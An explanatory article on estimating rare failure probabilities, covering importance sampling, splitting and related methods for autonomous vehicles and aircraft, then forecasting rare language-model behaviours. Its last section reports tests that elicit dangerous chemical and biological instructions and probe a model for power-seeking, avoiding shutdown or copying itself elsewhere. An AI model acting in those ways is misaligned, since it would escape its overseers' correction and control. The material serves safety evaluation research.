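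A driving simulation may have hundreds of disturbances, and the software may switch abruptly from braking to driving on. The failure boundary could therefore have many corners and separate pieces. Using FORM to convert the likelihood of one collision into a failure probability would be unjustified without further evidence about the boundary's shape.

### What a typical failure looks like

The most-likely failure can also give a misleading picture of how failures happen. Broccardo and Royset (2026), in *Beyond the Design Point*, note that the design point marks the most likely way to reach the failure boundary, not the expected state of a system that has failed. They propose a second reference point, the mean failure point, which is farther inside the failure set. For a flat boundary its distance from the origin is

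λ(β) = φ(β) / Φ(−β)

where φ is the standard normal density. In the ten-reading car, λ(4.743) is about 4.94, which corresponds to ten errors of 1.56.

Collisions rarely have ten equal errors. The sum must exceed 15, but the individual errors can vary around their average almost as much as on any other trip. In a typical collision, the largest error is about 3.1 and the smallest is close to zero. Fewer than one collision in a thousand is within a distance of 1 of the most likely failure. An engineer who saw only the most likely failure might look for a fault that biases every reading equally, even though most collisions come from a mixture of large and small errors.

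FORM is still exact for this car because it needs a flat boundary, not a cluster of failures around the design point. Importance sampling can be more sensitive to where the failures are. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) cites work by Katafygiotis and Zuev on why drawing test cases around the design point becomes impractical in high dimensions.

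*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* measured how well a search for likely failures represents the rest. The researchers collected 1,000 failures of each test system by Monte Carlo sampling, which for a simulated lunar lander took two billion runs. They then compared these with the output of adaptive stress testing. Coverage is the share of the Monte Carlo failures that have at least one generated run close by:

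| System | Failure probability from Monte Carlo | Adaptive stress testing runs that failed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 91% | 3.1% |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 41% | 0.2% |

The search made the lander fail more than twice as often as the F-16, although under random sampling the F-16 failed about 200 times as often as the lander. For both systems, the failures the search found resembled only a small part of the full range of possible failures. The diffusion model in the same study reached 88% coverage for the lander and 98% for the F-16.

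Sometimes no single failure is representative. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* reports 707 million random simulations of a car at an intersection with another vehicle approaching from the south. The simulations produced 1,028 collisions, which were widely scattered, with no prominent failure mode.

### Sampling the failure distribution

The formula for the failure distribution divides the likelihood of each failing run by the failure probability:

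p(x | fail) = p(x) / P(fail) if x ∈ F, and 0 otherwise

Many algorithms can sample from this distribution without knowing P(fail), because dividing every likelihood by the same number leaves their ratios unchanged. For the same reason, the samples show how the system fails but not how often.

*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for this purpose. The algorithm treats a sequence of disturbances as the position of a ball on a surface that is lower where the likelihood is higher. It gives the ball a random push, follows its path using the slope of the surface, and takes the point it reaches as a candidate for the next sample. Following the slope allows the candidate to be far from the current sample without being very unlikely. The method calculates the slope by differentiating the entire simulation, including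 the system under test.

Safe runs have a likelihood of zero under the failure distribution, so the surface gives no indication of which way failure lies. Delecki and colleagues therefore replace the hard boundary with a smooth penalty:

log-likelihood = log N(Δ; 0, ε) + log p

Δ is the distance to failure, and N is a normal density with mean 0 and a small variance ε. A smaller ε approximates the true boundary better but makes the surface steeper. The method runs several sequences of samples, called chains, from different starting points to find separate groups of failures.

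The three systems tested were a neural network that balanced an upright pendulum while random torques disturbed it, a car in the crosswalk scenario from earlier work on adaptive stress testing, and a lunar lander that had to land softly using noisy measurements of its motion and altitude.

| System | Failure | Monte Carlo runs that failed | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
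| Pendulum | leans by 0.5 radians or more | 0.3% | 98% |
| Car at a crosswalk | hits the pedestrian | 0.05% | 78% |
| Lunar lander | lands faster than 6 metres per second | 0.003% | 16% |

Only the ordinary Monte Carlo figures estimate how often a system fails. For the lander, that estimate is about one failure in 30,000 runs. Delecki and colleagues say their method found failures 5 to 10 times faster than the alternatives, but in their table its advantage over Monte Carlo for the lander is only about 2.4 times.

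Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also found a greater variety of failures. At the crosswalk, the other methods found only collisions caused mainly by sensor noise, while it also found some in which the pedestrian changed course. In the lander's most likely failure mode, small errors first made the altitude seem slightly too low, then larger errors made it seem too high and stopped the lander from increasing thrust at a critical moment.

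For the pendulum, the most likely failure the method found had a density about 14 million times that of a failure with the average log-likelihood. However, the samples may not represent the failure distribution accurately. Ordinary Monte Carlo draws failures exactly from that distribution, and their log-likelihood averaged −18.4, compared with −24.7 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, so a typical failure from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was about 500 times less likely than one from ordinary Monte Carlo.

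The chains are a plausible explanation. Falls in one direction had an average log-likelihood of −28.1, and falls in the other averaged −17.4. The overall average was −24.7, which implies that about two thirds of the sampled failures were in the less likely direction. A chain that starts among those failures may stay there and contribute its full 1,000 samples, however unlikely those failures are.

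### Comparing a found failure with ordinary runs

It is fairer to compare the likelihood of a found failure with the likelihoods of typical runs than with 1. One way is to calculate the share of ordinary runs that are no more likely than the failure. In the example of the car with ten readings, the squared errors in a collision with ten errors of 1.6 sum to 25.6, and about one ordinary trip in 230 has a sum at least that large. For a collision with ten errors of 5, the sum is 250, and the probability that an ordinary trip has a sum at least that large is about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁸. The comparison distinguishes a collision under fairly ordinary conditions from one that will almost certainly never happen. The runs being compared must have the same number of time steps, because each extra step changes the likelihood.

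A result from Mudireddy and colleagues allows a similar comparison for text. A tester can calculate the average of −log₂(probability) per token for the harmful output and subtract the average entropy at the same positions. Suppose the output has 400 tokens and −log₂(probability) has a standard deviation of 2 bits at each token. The average then has a standard deviation of 2/√400 = 0.1 bits. If the harmful output's average is one bit above the average entropy, it is ten standard deviations away. A bound that Mudireddy and colleagues derive informally puts the chance of a gap this large at no more than 1%, though the true chance could be far smaller.

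These comparisons show whether the example is unusual, not how often the system fails. One trip in 230 is as unlikely as the collision with ten errors of 1.6, yet only about one in 950,000 ends in a collision. To learn how often failures like the example occur, an engineer needs the probability of their failure mode:

P(mode) = P(fail) × share of failures that belong to the mode

Samples from the failure distribution can provide the share of failures that belong to one mode, but an error in that share makes the mode's estimated probability wrong by the same factor. Suppose the pendulum fails in 0.3% of runs and a tenth of those failures are falls in the less likely direction. The probability of such a fall is then 0.03%. If two thirds of the sampled failures were falls in that direction, the estimate would be 0.2%, nearly seven times too high.

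## How is the probability of a rare failure estimated in simulation?

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is to run the simulation many times under the environment model and count the failures, but a rare failure can require hundreds of millions of runs. Importance sampling, the cross-entropy method and multilevel splitting need far fewer runs because they make failures more common and then correct the estimate for this. Without the correction, the share of tests that fail depends on the test method as well as the system. The corrected estimate can still be badly wrong if the tests miss one kind of failure or if a handful of runs dominate the result.

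### Monte Carlo sampling

A Monte Carlo estimate is the number of failures divided by the number of runs, n. If the true failure probability is P, the estimate has a standard deviation of √(P(1 − P)/n). Dividing by P gives the relative standard error:

relative standard error = √((1 − P) / nP) ≈ 1/√(nP)

Since nP is the expected number of failures, precision depends on how many failures the tester sees. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures. For the ten-reading car, which collides 1.05 times in a million trips, that means about 95 million runs. Halving the error would take four times as many runs.

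Researchers sometimes run this many simulations to get a reliable estimate for checking faster methods. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* reports 1,028 collisions in 707 million runs, which gives a failure probability of 1.45 × 10⁻⁶ with a relative standard error of about 3%. Simulating this scenario and three others took three weeks on a dedicated computer cluster. The two billion lunar lander runs in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* would have taken 520 days on a single processor core.

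Crash records from real roads have the same problem. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the probability of a crash in any one time step between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶. At 10⁻⁹, a record of a billion time steps would contain one crash on average, and the relative standard error of the estimated probability would be about 100%.

### The rule of three

When no run fails, the Monte Carlo estimate is zero, but the upper limit of about 3/n given earlier still applies. It follows from the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs, which is (1 − P)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of P that makes this chance 5%:

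(1 − P)ⁿ = 0.05, so P ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Showing that a failure probability is below one in a million therefore takes 3 million runs without a failure. Warner and colleagues needed about 26 hours for 2,000 runs of their truck, so at that pace the test would take about four and a half years. A system that meets the target can also fail the test. For example, a planner that collides once in 2 million runs has a 78% chance of at least one collision in 3 million runs.

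The rule only applies to independent runs drawn from the environment model. It gives no limit when a search algorithm chose the conditions.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws its runs from a different distribution, q, called the proposal, in which failures are common. Multiplying and dividing by q leaves the failure probability unchanged:

P(fail) = ∫ 1{x ∈ F} p(x) dx = ∫ 1{x ∈ F} [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx

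The last integral is an average over runs drawn from q, so a tester can estimate it from n such runs:

estimate = (1/n) × sum of w(x) over the runs that fail, where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

The weight w(x) corrects for how much more often a run x occurs in testing than in operation. If the proposal makes a failing run 1,000 times more likely, that run counts as one thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the environment model can.

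The best proposal is the failure distribution. Every run sampled from it would fail and have a weight of exactly P(fail), so a single run would give the answer. Calculating that weight requires already knowing P(fail), so practical methods use a proposal that approximates the failure distribution.

In the ten-reading car, the most likely collision has ten errors just above 1.5. Suppose the tester shifts the mean of each error from 0 to 1.5 and keeps the standard deviation at 1. The sum of the errors, S, then averages 15, and half the runs end in a collision. The weight of each run is

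w = exp(11.25 − 1.5 × S)

A collision with a sum of 15.5 has a weight of 6.1 × 10⁻⁶, and one with a sum of 20 has a weight of 7.2 × 10⁻⁹. The average weight over all runs, counting safe runs as zero, is 1.05 × 10⁻⁶, which is the estimated probability of a collision. Estimating it to a relative standard error of 10% takes about 540 runs, compared with 95 million under ordinary sampling.

Other proposals for the same car give very different results:

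| How the tester draws each error | Runs that collide | Runs needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| From the environment model | 0.0001% | 95 million |
| Normal with mean 1 | 5.7% | 2,600 |
| Normal with mean 1.5 | 50% | 540 |
| Normal with mean 2 | 94% | 1,800 |
| Uniform from −5 to 5 | 5% | 28 million |

Raising the mean from 1.5 to 2 produces more collisions but a less precise estimate, because many of the extra collisions are improbable and have tiny weights. The uniform proposal makes collisions about as common as a mean of 1 does, but it needs over 10,000 times as many runs. Most of its collisions are so unlikely that they add almost nothing to the estimate, which depends on a few likely ones that the tester will rarely draw.

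### Missed failures and dominant weights

Suppose the ten-reading car also crashes when its errors sum to less than −15. The gap then looks too narrow, so the car brakes hard and the vehicle behind hits it. By symmetry, the failure probability doubles to 2.1 × 10⁻⁶. A tester who shifts every mean to 1.5 would almost certainly still report about 1.05 × 10⁻⁶. The chance of drawing a rear-end crash from this proposal is about 10⁻²¹ per run, and its weight would be at least 4.5 × 10¹⁴. The estimate is unbiased only because of these rear-end crashes, which will never be drawn in practice. The spread of the weights would not reveal the problem, since all the collisions in the sample come from one side.

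The tester can fix this by drawing half the runs with a mean of 1.5 and half with a mean of −1.5, and calculating the weights from the combined distribution. This again takes about 540 runs in total, but the tester has to know or suspect that the second kind of crash exists.

The other problem, a few dominant weights, is easier to detect. A common check is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

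If one of 100 failing runs has 90% of the total weight and the others share the rest equally, the effective sample size is about 1.2. Such uneven weights are more likely in long simulations, because a run's weight is a product of ratios, one for each disturbance, and small mismatches multiply.

### The cross-entropy method

For the ten-reading car, the best shift is easy to calculate. For most systems the tester has to learn a proposal from simulations, and the cross-entropy method does this in rounds. It looks for the proposal that gives the highest average log-density to runs from the failure distribution, which is the same as minimising a measure of the difference between the two distributions. Since failures are too rare to sample at the start, it approaches them gradually:

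1. Draw a batch of runs from the current proposal, beginning with the environment model.
2. Keep the runs that came closest to failure, for example the top 10%. If more than 10% failed, keep all the failures.
3. Give each of these runs its importance weight, p(x)/q(x).
4. Fit a new proposal to the weighted runs.
5. Repeat until enough runs fail, then draw a final batch and calculate the importance sampling estimate.

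In the ten-reading car, with very large batches and the standard deviation fixed at 1, the mean of each error moves from 0 to 0.56, 1.05, 1.52 and 1.56. The final value is the average error in a real collision. Four rounds of 1,000 runs each, plus 540 runs for the estimate, add up to about 4,500 runs.

The method works well here because the collisions form a single group that a shifted normal distribution can represent. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) tested it on a pendulum that can fall left or right. The method's proposal pushed the pendulum in only one direction, and its estimates averaged about half the true failure probability, as in the example of the rear-end crash.

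A more flexible proposal can give even worse estimates. In *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024) used the cross-entropy method to train a neural network that generated perception errors for a simulated car. For one traffic rule, the share of runs that broke it rose during training while the estimated probability fell. Innes and Ramamoorthy think the network learned to produce a small set of very unlikely failures. For another rule, the method's estimates averaged 7.6 × 10⁻²², while the true probability was about 2 × 10⁻³.

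### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting needs no proposal. It divides the path to failure into stages and multiplies the probabilities of passing from one stage to the next. If the thresholds γ₁, γ₂, … γ_M come steadily closer to failure, and γ_M is failure itself, then

P(fail) = P(reach γ₁) × P(reach γ₂ | reached γ₁) × … × P(reach γ_M | reached γ_M₋₁)

Half of all trips in the ten-reading car have errors that sum to more than 0. About half of those have a sum above 2.13, and half of those have a sum above 3.64. After about twenty such halvings, the threshold reaches 15, and the fraction of trips above it is one half multiplied by itself twenty times, or about one in a million. At each step, the tester only has to estimate a probability of about 50%, which takes few runs.

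Innes and Ramamoorthy's version works as follows:

1. Run 250 simulations from the environment model and record how close each came to breaking the rule.
2. Discard the 25 safest runs, and set the threshold at the level that the others passed.
3. Replace each discarded run with a copy of a surviving one, up to the moment when the survivor first passed the threshold.
4. Simulate the rest of the copied run again with new random disturbances.
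5. Repeat until the threshold reaches failure.

Each stage keeps 90% of the runs, so the estimated probability of failure is 0.9 raised to the number of stages, times the share of runs in the final set that fail. Estimating a probability of 2 × 10⁻³ takes about 59 stages.

The test scenario was a four-second highway lane change with an obstacle ahead and two other vehicles merging. The disturbances were errors in detecting and locating the other vehicles, drawn from a model fitted to 65,500 records of a real lidar detector's performance. Innes and Ramamoorthy used 100,000 ordinary simulations as the reference and averaged each method over five repetitions:

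| Rule the car broke | Reference | Monte Carlo, 250 runs | Cross-entropy method | Multilevel splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 9.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻² | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.8 × 10⁻³ |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 0 | 7.6 × 10⁻²² | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Do not hold up traffic | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 0 | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4.7 × 10⁻³ |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 0 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

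Splitting gave the closest estimates for the first three rules. For the fourth, the rarest violation, the other methods found no violations and so estimated zero, while splitting's estimate was about seven times too high and varied widely between repetitions. The reference value for that rule is uncertain, since 100,000 runs would contain only about five violations. The comparison with Monte Carlo is uneven because splitting simulates another 25 partial runs at every stage.

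If too few distinct runs survive to be copied, the whole set may come from one or two original runs and explore only one way of failing. Innes and Ramamoorthy found that discarding too many or too few runs per stage often left every run equally close to failure, so the algorithm could not continue.

*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines stages of this kind with importance sampling from several proposals at once. When the effective sample size falls too low, the algorithm evens out the samples' weights before fitting the next proposals. The final estimate is a weighted average of the estimates from each round, with more weight on later rounds.

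### Bayesian safety validation

If each simulation is expensive, a tester can fit a cheap statistical model to the results and estimate the failure probability from that. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, used a Gaussian process, which predicts the result at untested points from nearby tested ones and also gives the uncertainty of each prediction. Their algorithm chooses three new test points in every round:

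- a point where the prediction is most uncertain, to look for undiscovered failures
- a point on the predicted boundary between safe and failing conditions, to locate it more exactly
- a point drawn from the predicted failures in proportion to its likelihood, to refine the part that matters most for the probability

All three choices favour likely conditions at first, and the preference fades from the search for uncertain points and boundaries as testing continues. At the end, the algorithm predicts the result at each point of a 500 × 500 grid and calculates

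P(fail) ≈ (sum of p(x) over the points predicted to fail) / (sum of p(x) over all points)

Moss and colleagues first tested the algorithm on three artificial problems with known answers. They compared it with four standard ways of choosing test points, such as a regular grid or uniform random draws. Each method used 999 tests and fitted the same kind of Gaussian process:

| Problem | Error of Bayesian safety validation | Errors of the four alternatives |
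|---|---|---|
| One failure region | 0.7% | 26% to 58% |
| Two square failure regions | 0.7% | 17% to 27% |
| Three rounded failure regions | 0.1% | 0.3% to 10% |

They also ran the two-square problem with only 90 tests and some of the three choices switched off. When they drew points only from predicted failures, 71% of tests failed, the most of any version, but the estimated probability was wrong by 22%. When they tested only the most uncertain points, 4% of tests failed and the estimate was wrong by 4%. With all three choices switched on, 30% of tests failed and the estimate was wrong by 3.6%.

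The practical case was a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during a landing approach. The algorithm varied the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway, and a flight simulator produced the image for each combination. In the environment model, the angle had a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and shorter distances were more likely. A failure was an image in which the network missed the runway.

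The network failed in 571 of the 999 tests, or 57%, but the estimated failure probability was 0.58%. Ordinary Monte Carlo sampling would have produced about six failures in the same number of tests. The estimate settled after a little over 400 tests, but no one knows the true value for this system, so it could still be wrong. Moss and colleagues reported that the work was supporting the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft by the US Federal Aviation Administration.

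A grid can closely cover every condition when there are only two variables, but a grid with 500 values for each of ten variables would have about 10²⁷ points. The computation needed to fit a Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of tests. Moss and colleagues suggest adaptive importance sampling for larger problems. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) uses the same simulations to fit both a Gaussian process and a proposal distribution, instead of dividing the simulations between them.

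### State-dependent proposals

A simulated flight may have hundreds of disturbances, and the disturbance most likely to cause a failure depends on what has happened so far. A pendulum that is already leaning left will fall most easily if the next push is also to the left. Delecki and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to choose a proposal at each time step from the current state, s. The network gives the mean and spread of a normal distribution from which the simulator draws the disturbance. The weight of a complete run is the product over its time steps:

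w = product of p(xₜ | sₜ) / q(xₜ | sₜ)

To train the network, the algorithm keeps a set of runs and simulates a candidate to replace each one. It always accepts a candidate whose weight is higher than the current run's. Otherwise, it accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the candidate's weight divided by the current run's weight. The weights include a factor that rises smoothly from near 0 for safe runs to near 1 for failures, so the algorithm can make progress before it finds a failure. The algorithm then trains the network on the updated set. The final importance sampling estimate uses all the simulated runs, including rejected ones.

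Delecki and colleagues compared this method with Monte Carlo sampling, the cross-entropy method and an earlier method that learns a proposal by reinforcement learning. They gave each method 50,000 runs and repeated the test ten times. The table shows the average size of the error as a percentage of the reference value, which came from 10 million Monte Carlo runs:

| System | Reference probability | Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | Reinforcement learning | State-dependent |
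|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

State-dependent proposals were the most accurate on all four systems. For the pendulum, 50,000 Monte Carlo runs contain about one failure on average, which explains the large error of the Monte Carlo estimate. The reference value is based on about 196 failures and has a relative standard error of about 7%, so the 6% error of state-dependent proposals is within the uncertainty of the reference.

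The trained proposals also show how the systems fail. For the F-16, the network increased the error in the measured roll angle just before the aircraft should have begun to pull up, which delayed the manoeuvre.

### Crash rates in simulated traffic

Estimating a crash rate per mile requires simulating ordinary traffic as well as dangerous moments. *TeraSim* (2025) points out that predefined test scenarios cannot provide this rate, because they do not occur in testing at the same rate as on the road. TeraSim instead simulates traffic whose behaviour statistically matches recorded driving, then makes crashes more frequent and corrects the estimate for the change.

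*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses TeraSim for a test of this kind. At each moment the simulator identifies the nearby vehicle that poses the greatest danger and changes the probabilities of its next manoeuvre. It scores each manoeuvre by multiplying how often drivers make it by the chance that it leads to a crash. Suppose a driver has a 0.1% chance of cutting in, which leads to a crash 5% of the time, and otherwise drives on with a one-in-a-million chance of a crash. The scores are 5 × 10⁻⁵ and about 1 × 10⁻⁶. If the simulator sampled manoeuvres in proportion to their scores, the driver would cut in 98% of the time, and each cut-in would have a weight of about 0.001.

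The crash probability of the software being tested is unknown, so the simulator uses a model of human drivers as a stand-in for the software. If the software has a weakness that human drivers do not share, the simulator may seldom create the situations that expose it. The estimate would be unbiased in theory, but any test of practical size could miss those crashes.

The starting traffic model also has to produce crashes at a realistic rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) gives simulated drivers small probabilities of making various human errors, then adjusts these probabilities until each type of crash is about as frequent as it is in real crash statistics.

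### Diffusion models and other recent proposals

Diffusion-based failure sampling produces varied and fairly realistic failures, but it does not estimate the failure probability. Using a diffusion model as the proposal for importance sampling would require the density q(x) of each generated run, which the model does not directly give because it builds the run through many denoising steps.

*Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) addresses this by steering a trained diffusion model towards a rare event and updating the weight of each sample at every denoising step. The algorithm can copy samples with high weights and drop those with low weights, which helps prevent a few samples from dominating. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* treats guided diffusion as exponential tilting, which multiplies a distribution by a factor that grows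 exponentially with some measure of danger. Shifting the ten-reading car's errors to a mean of 1.5 is a simple case, since it multiplies the density of each run by a factor proportional to exp(1.5 × S).

*Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) combines several normalizing flows to reduce the risk of missing failure modes. Normalizing flows are neural networks that generate samples and also give their exact density. During training, a penalty pushes the flows apart so that they cover different failures, and part of the sampling still explores elsewhere. The method gave accurate estimates on test problems with several failure modes, but no finite set of samples can guarantee that the method has found every mode.

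*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an importance sampling estimate with an error bound that holds at a chosen confidence level after a finite number of runs. Many adaptive methods are only guaranteed to approach the right answer as the number of runs grows without limit.

### Why a search's failure share is not a probability

The share of a search's tests that fail estimates the failure probability under the search's own distribution, q. This share can change even when the system and its environment stay the same. When Warner and colleagues tuned adaptive stress testing for their truck, one change to the learning rate (how fast the algorithm adjusts its neural network) reduced the share of runs that crashed from 96% to 3%.

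As in the earlier comparison of the lunar lander with the F-16, the share can also give the wrong order of danger. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* gives both figures for a car at an intersection, with another vehicle approaching from each of four directions:

| Other vehicle comes from | Collisions under the environment model | Collisions among the diffusion model's samples |
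|---|---|---|
| North | 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5% |
| East | 9.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6% |
| West | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.9% |
| South | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 21.3% |

Under the environment model, a collision with a vehicle from the north is about 520 times more likely than one with a vehicle from the south. The diffusion model's samples, however, make the south seem the most dangerous direction and the north the least.

A tester can turn a search result into an estimate by centring a proposal on the failure found. The quality of the estimate then depends on which failure the search returned. In the ten-reading car, one search returned ten errors of 1.6. Sampling normal errors with a mean of 1.6 would give a 10% relative standard error in about 550 runs. A search that minimised robustness returned ten errors of 5. With a mean of 5, virtually every run would end in a collision, but a typical weight would be about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵,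 and the same precision would take about 10²⁹ runs. Any test of realistic size would therefore give an estimated failure probability of almost zero.

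## How is the probability of a rare language-model failure estimated?

A language model's failure can be rare because users rarely write the prompts that cause it, or because the model rarely gives the bad response to a common prompt. Most estimation methods measure only one of these two kinds of rarity. Importance sampling with an altered copy of the model can estimate the chance of a rare response to a fixed prompt, and extreme-value statistics can extrapolate from a few hundred test prompts to many thousands. Both have worked in controlled tests, but their results apply to real use only if the test prompts resemble the ones users write.

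### Rare prompts and rare responses

A language model normally draws each token at random, so the same prompt can lead to a safe response on one occasion and a harmful one on the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled response to it shows the behaviour in question. If p(x) is the likelihood that a user writes prompt x, and e(x) is its elicitation probability, then

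P(fail) = sum over all prompts of p(x) × e(x)

A failure can be rare because few prompts trigger it or because the model seldom produces it in response to any given prompt. Suppose one model always gives a harmful response to one prompt in a million and never to any other, while a second model gives a harmful response to every prompt with a probability of one in a million. Both produce about one harmful response per million messages. A test that samples 10,000 responses to each of 100 ordinary prompts has a 63% chance of finding the second model's failure, but only a 0.01% chance of including a prompt that triggers the first model's. A user who finds a prompt that triggers the first model's failure can get the harmful response every time, while a user of the second model would need about a million attempts.

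Wu and Hilton set out the estimation problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They made the model always choose its highest-scoring token, so its response to a given prompt was never random and the probability of an output depended only on how rare the prompts that produce it were. Other researchers have since fixed the prompt and measured how rare the response is, and Jones and colleagues' framework covers both rare prompts and rare responses.

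### From one prompt to a whole deployment

Jones and colleagues wanted to use a small test to predict how a model would behave over a much larger number of prompts. A prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a particular kind of response, helps because it contains more information than a single pass or fail. Two prompts may both produce a refusal in testing, although one would produce a harmful response once in 100 attempts and the other once in a billion.

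They use three measures of risk for a deployment with n prompts:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, τ.
- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one response shows the behaviour when the model responds once to each prompt:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − e(x₁)) × (1 − e(x₂)) × … × (1 − e(xₙ))

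These three measures can differ widely for the same model. If 10,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of 0.03%, the worst-query risk is 0.03% and the behaviour frequency for a threshold of 50% is zero, but the aggregate risk is 95%. Jones and colleagues also found in their tests that aggregate risk could be high even when no single prompt reliably produced the harmful output.

### Extrapolating from the worst test prompts

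Most of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a small test is unlikely to include them. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the number of prompts grows. They forecast the worst-query risk for n prompts as Q(n), the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds.

They first convert each elicitation probability into a score:

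ψ = −log(−log e(x))

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives three possible forms for the upper tail of a distribution under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel form. The logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score then falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. If ψ(n) is the score that one prompt in n reaches, then

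log(1/n) = a × ψ(n) + b

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

The constants a and b come from fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, and a is negative. Under the formula, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor.

For example, suppose a test of 1,000 prompts shows that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, so each further tenfold increase multiplies it by two thirds:

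| Number of prompts, n | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

The same line gives the behaviour frequency. In this example, Q(n) reaches 50% when n is about 2.4 billion, so about one prompt in 2.4 billion would produce the behaviour at least half the time. To forecast aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues draw elicitation probabilities at random, from the test results for ordinary prompts and from the fitted line for the rarest ones.

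### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests used requests for instructions for making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual training to refuse generated 100,000 requests. Jones and colleagues then tested 100, 500 or 1,000 requests and used the results to forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models from which Anthropic had developed them.

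For comparison, they used a log-normal method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten:

| Quantity | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

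An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Larger tests gave better results, with 86% of forecasts within a factor of ten when 900 requests were used to forecast the risk for 90,000.

Jones and colleagues also counted underestimates, which could give a developer false reassurance. Their method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. An unbiased method would underestimate it about half the time, so theirs tends to overestimate.

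To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or of a keyword within it. The probability of one sentence leaves out every other wording that gives the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 requests and counted any response that contained the keyword. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and they correctly predicted whether any request would have an elicitation probability above 50% in 75% of cases.

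Jones and colleagues also tested prompts that were not attacks. They generated 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) for roles such as sales or medical assistant, then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.06 orders of magnitude. The average error rose to 0.19 for questions where no system prompt in the test had made the model more likely than not to choose the misaligned answer, which are the cases where a developer would need a forecast. A model's answers to such questions may differ from its behaviour in open-ended tasks.

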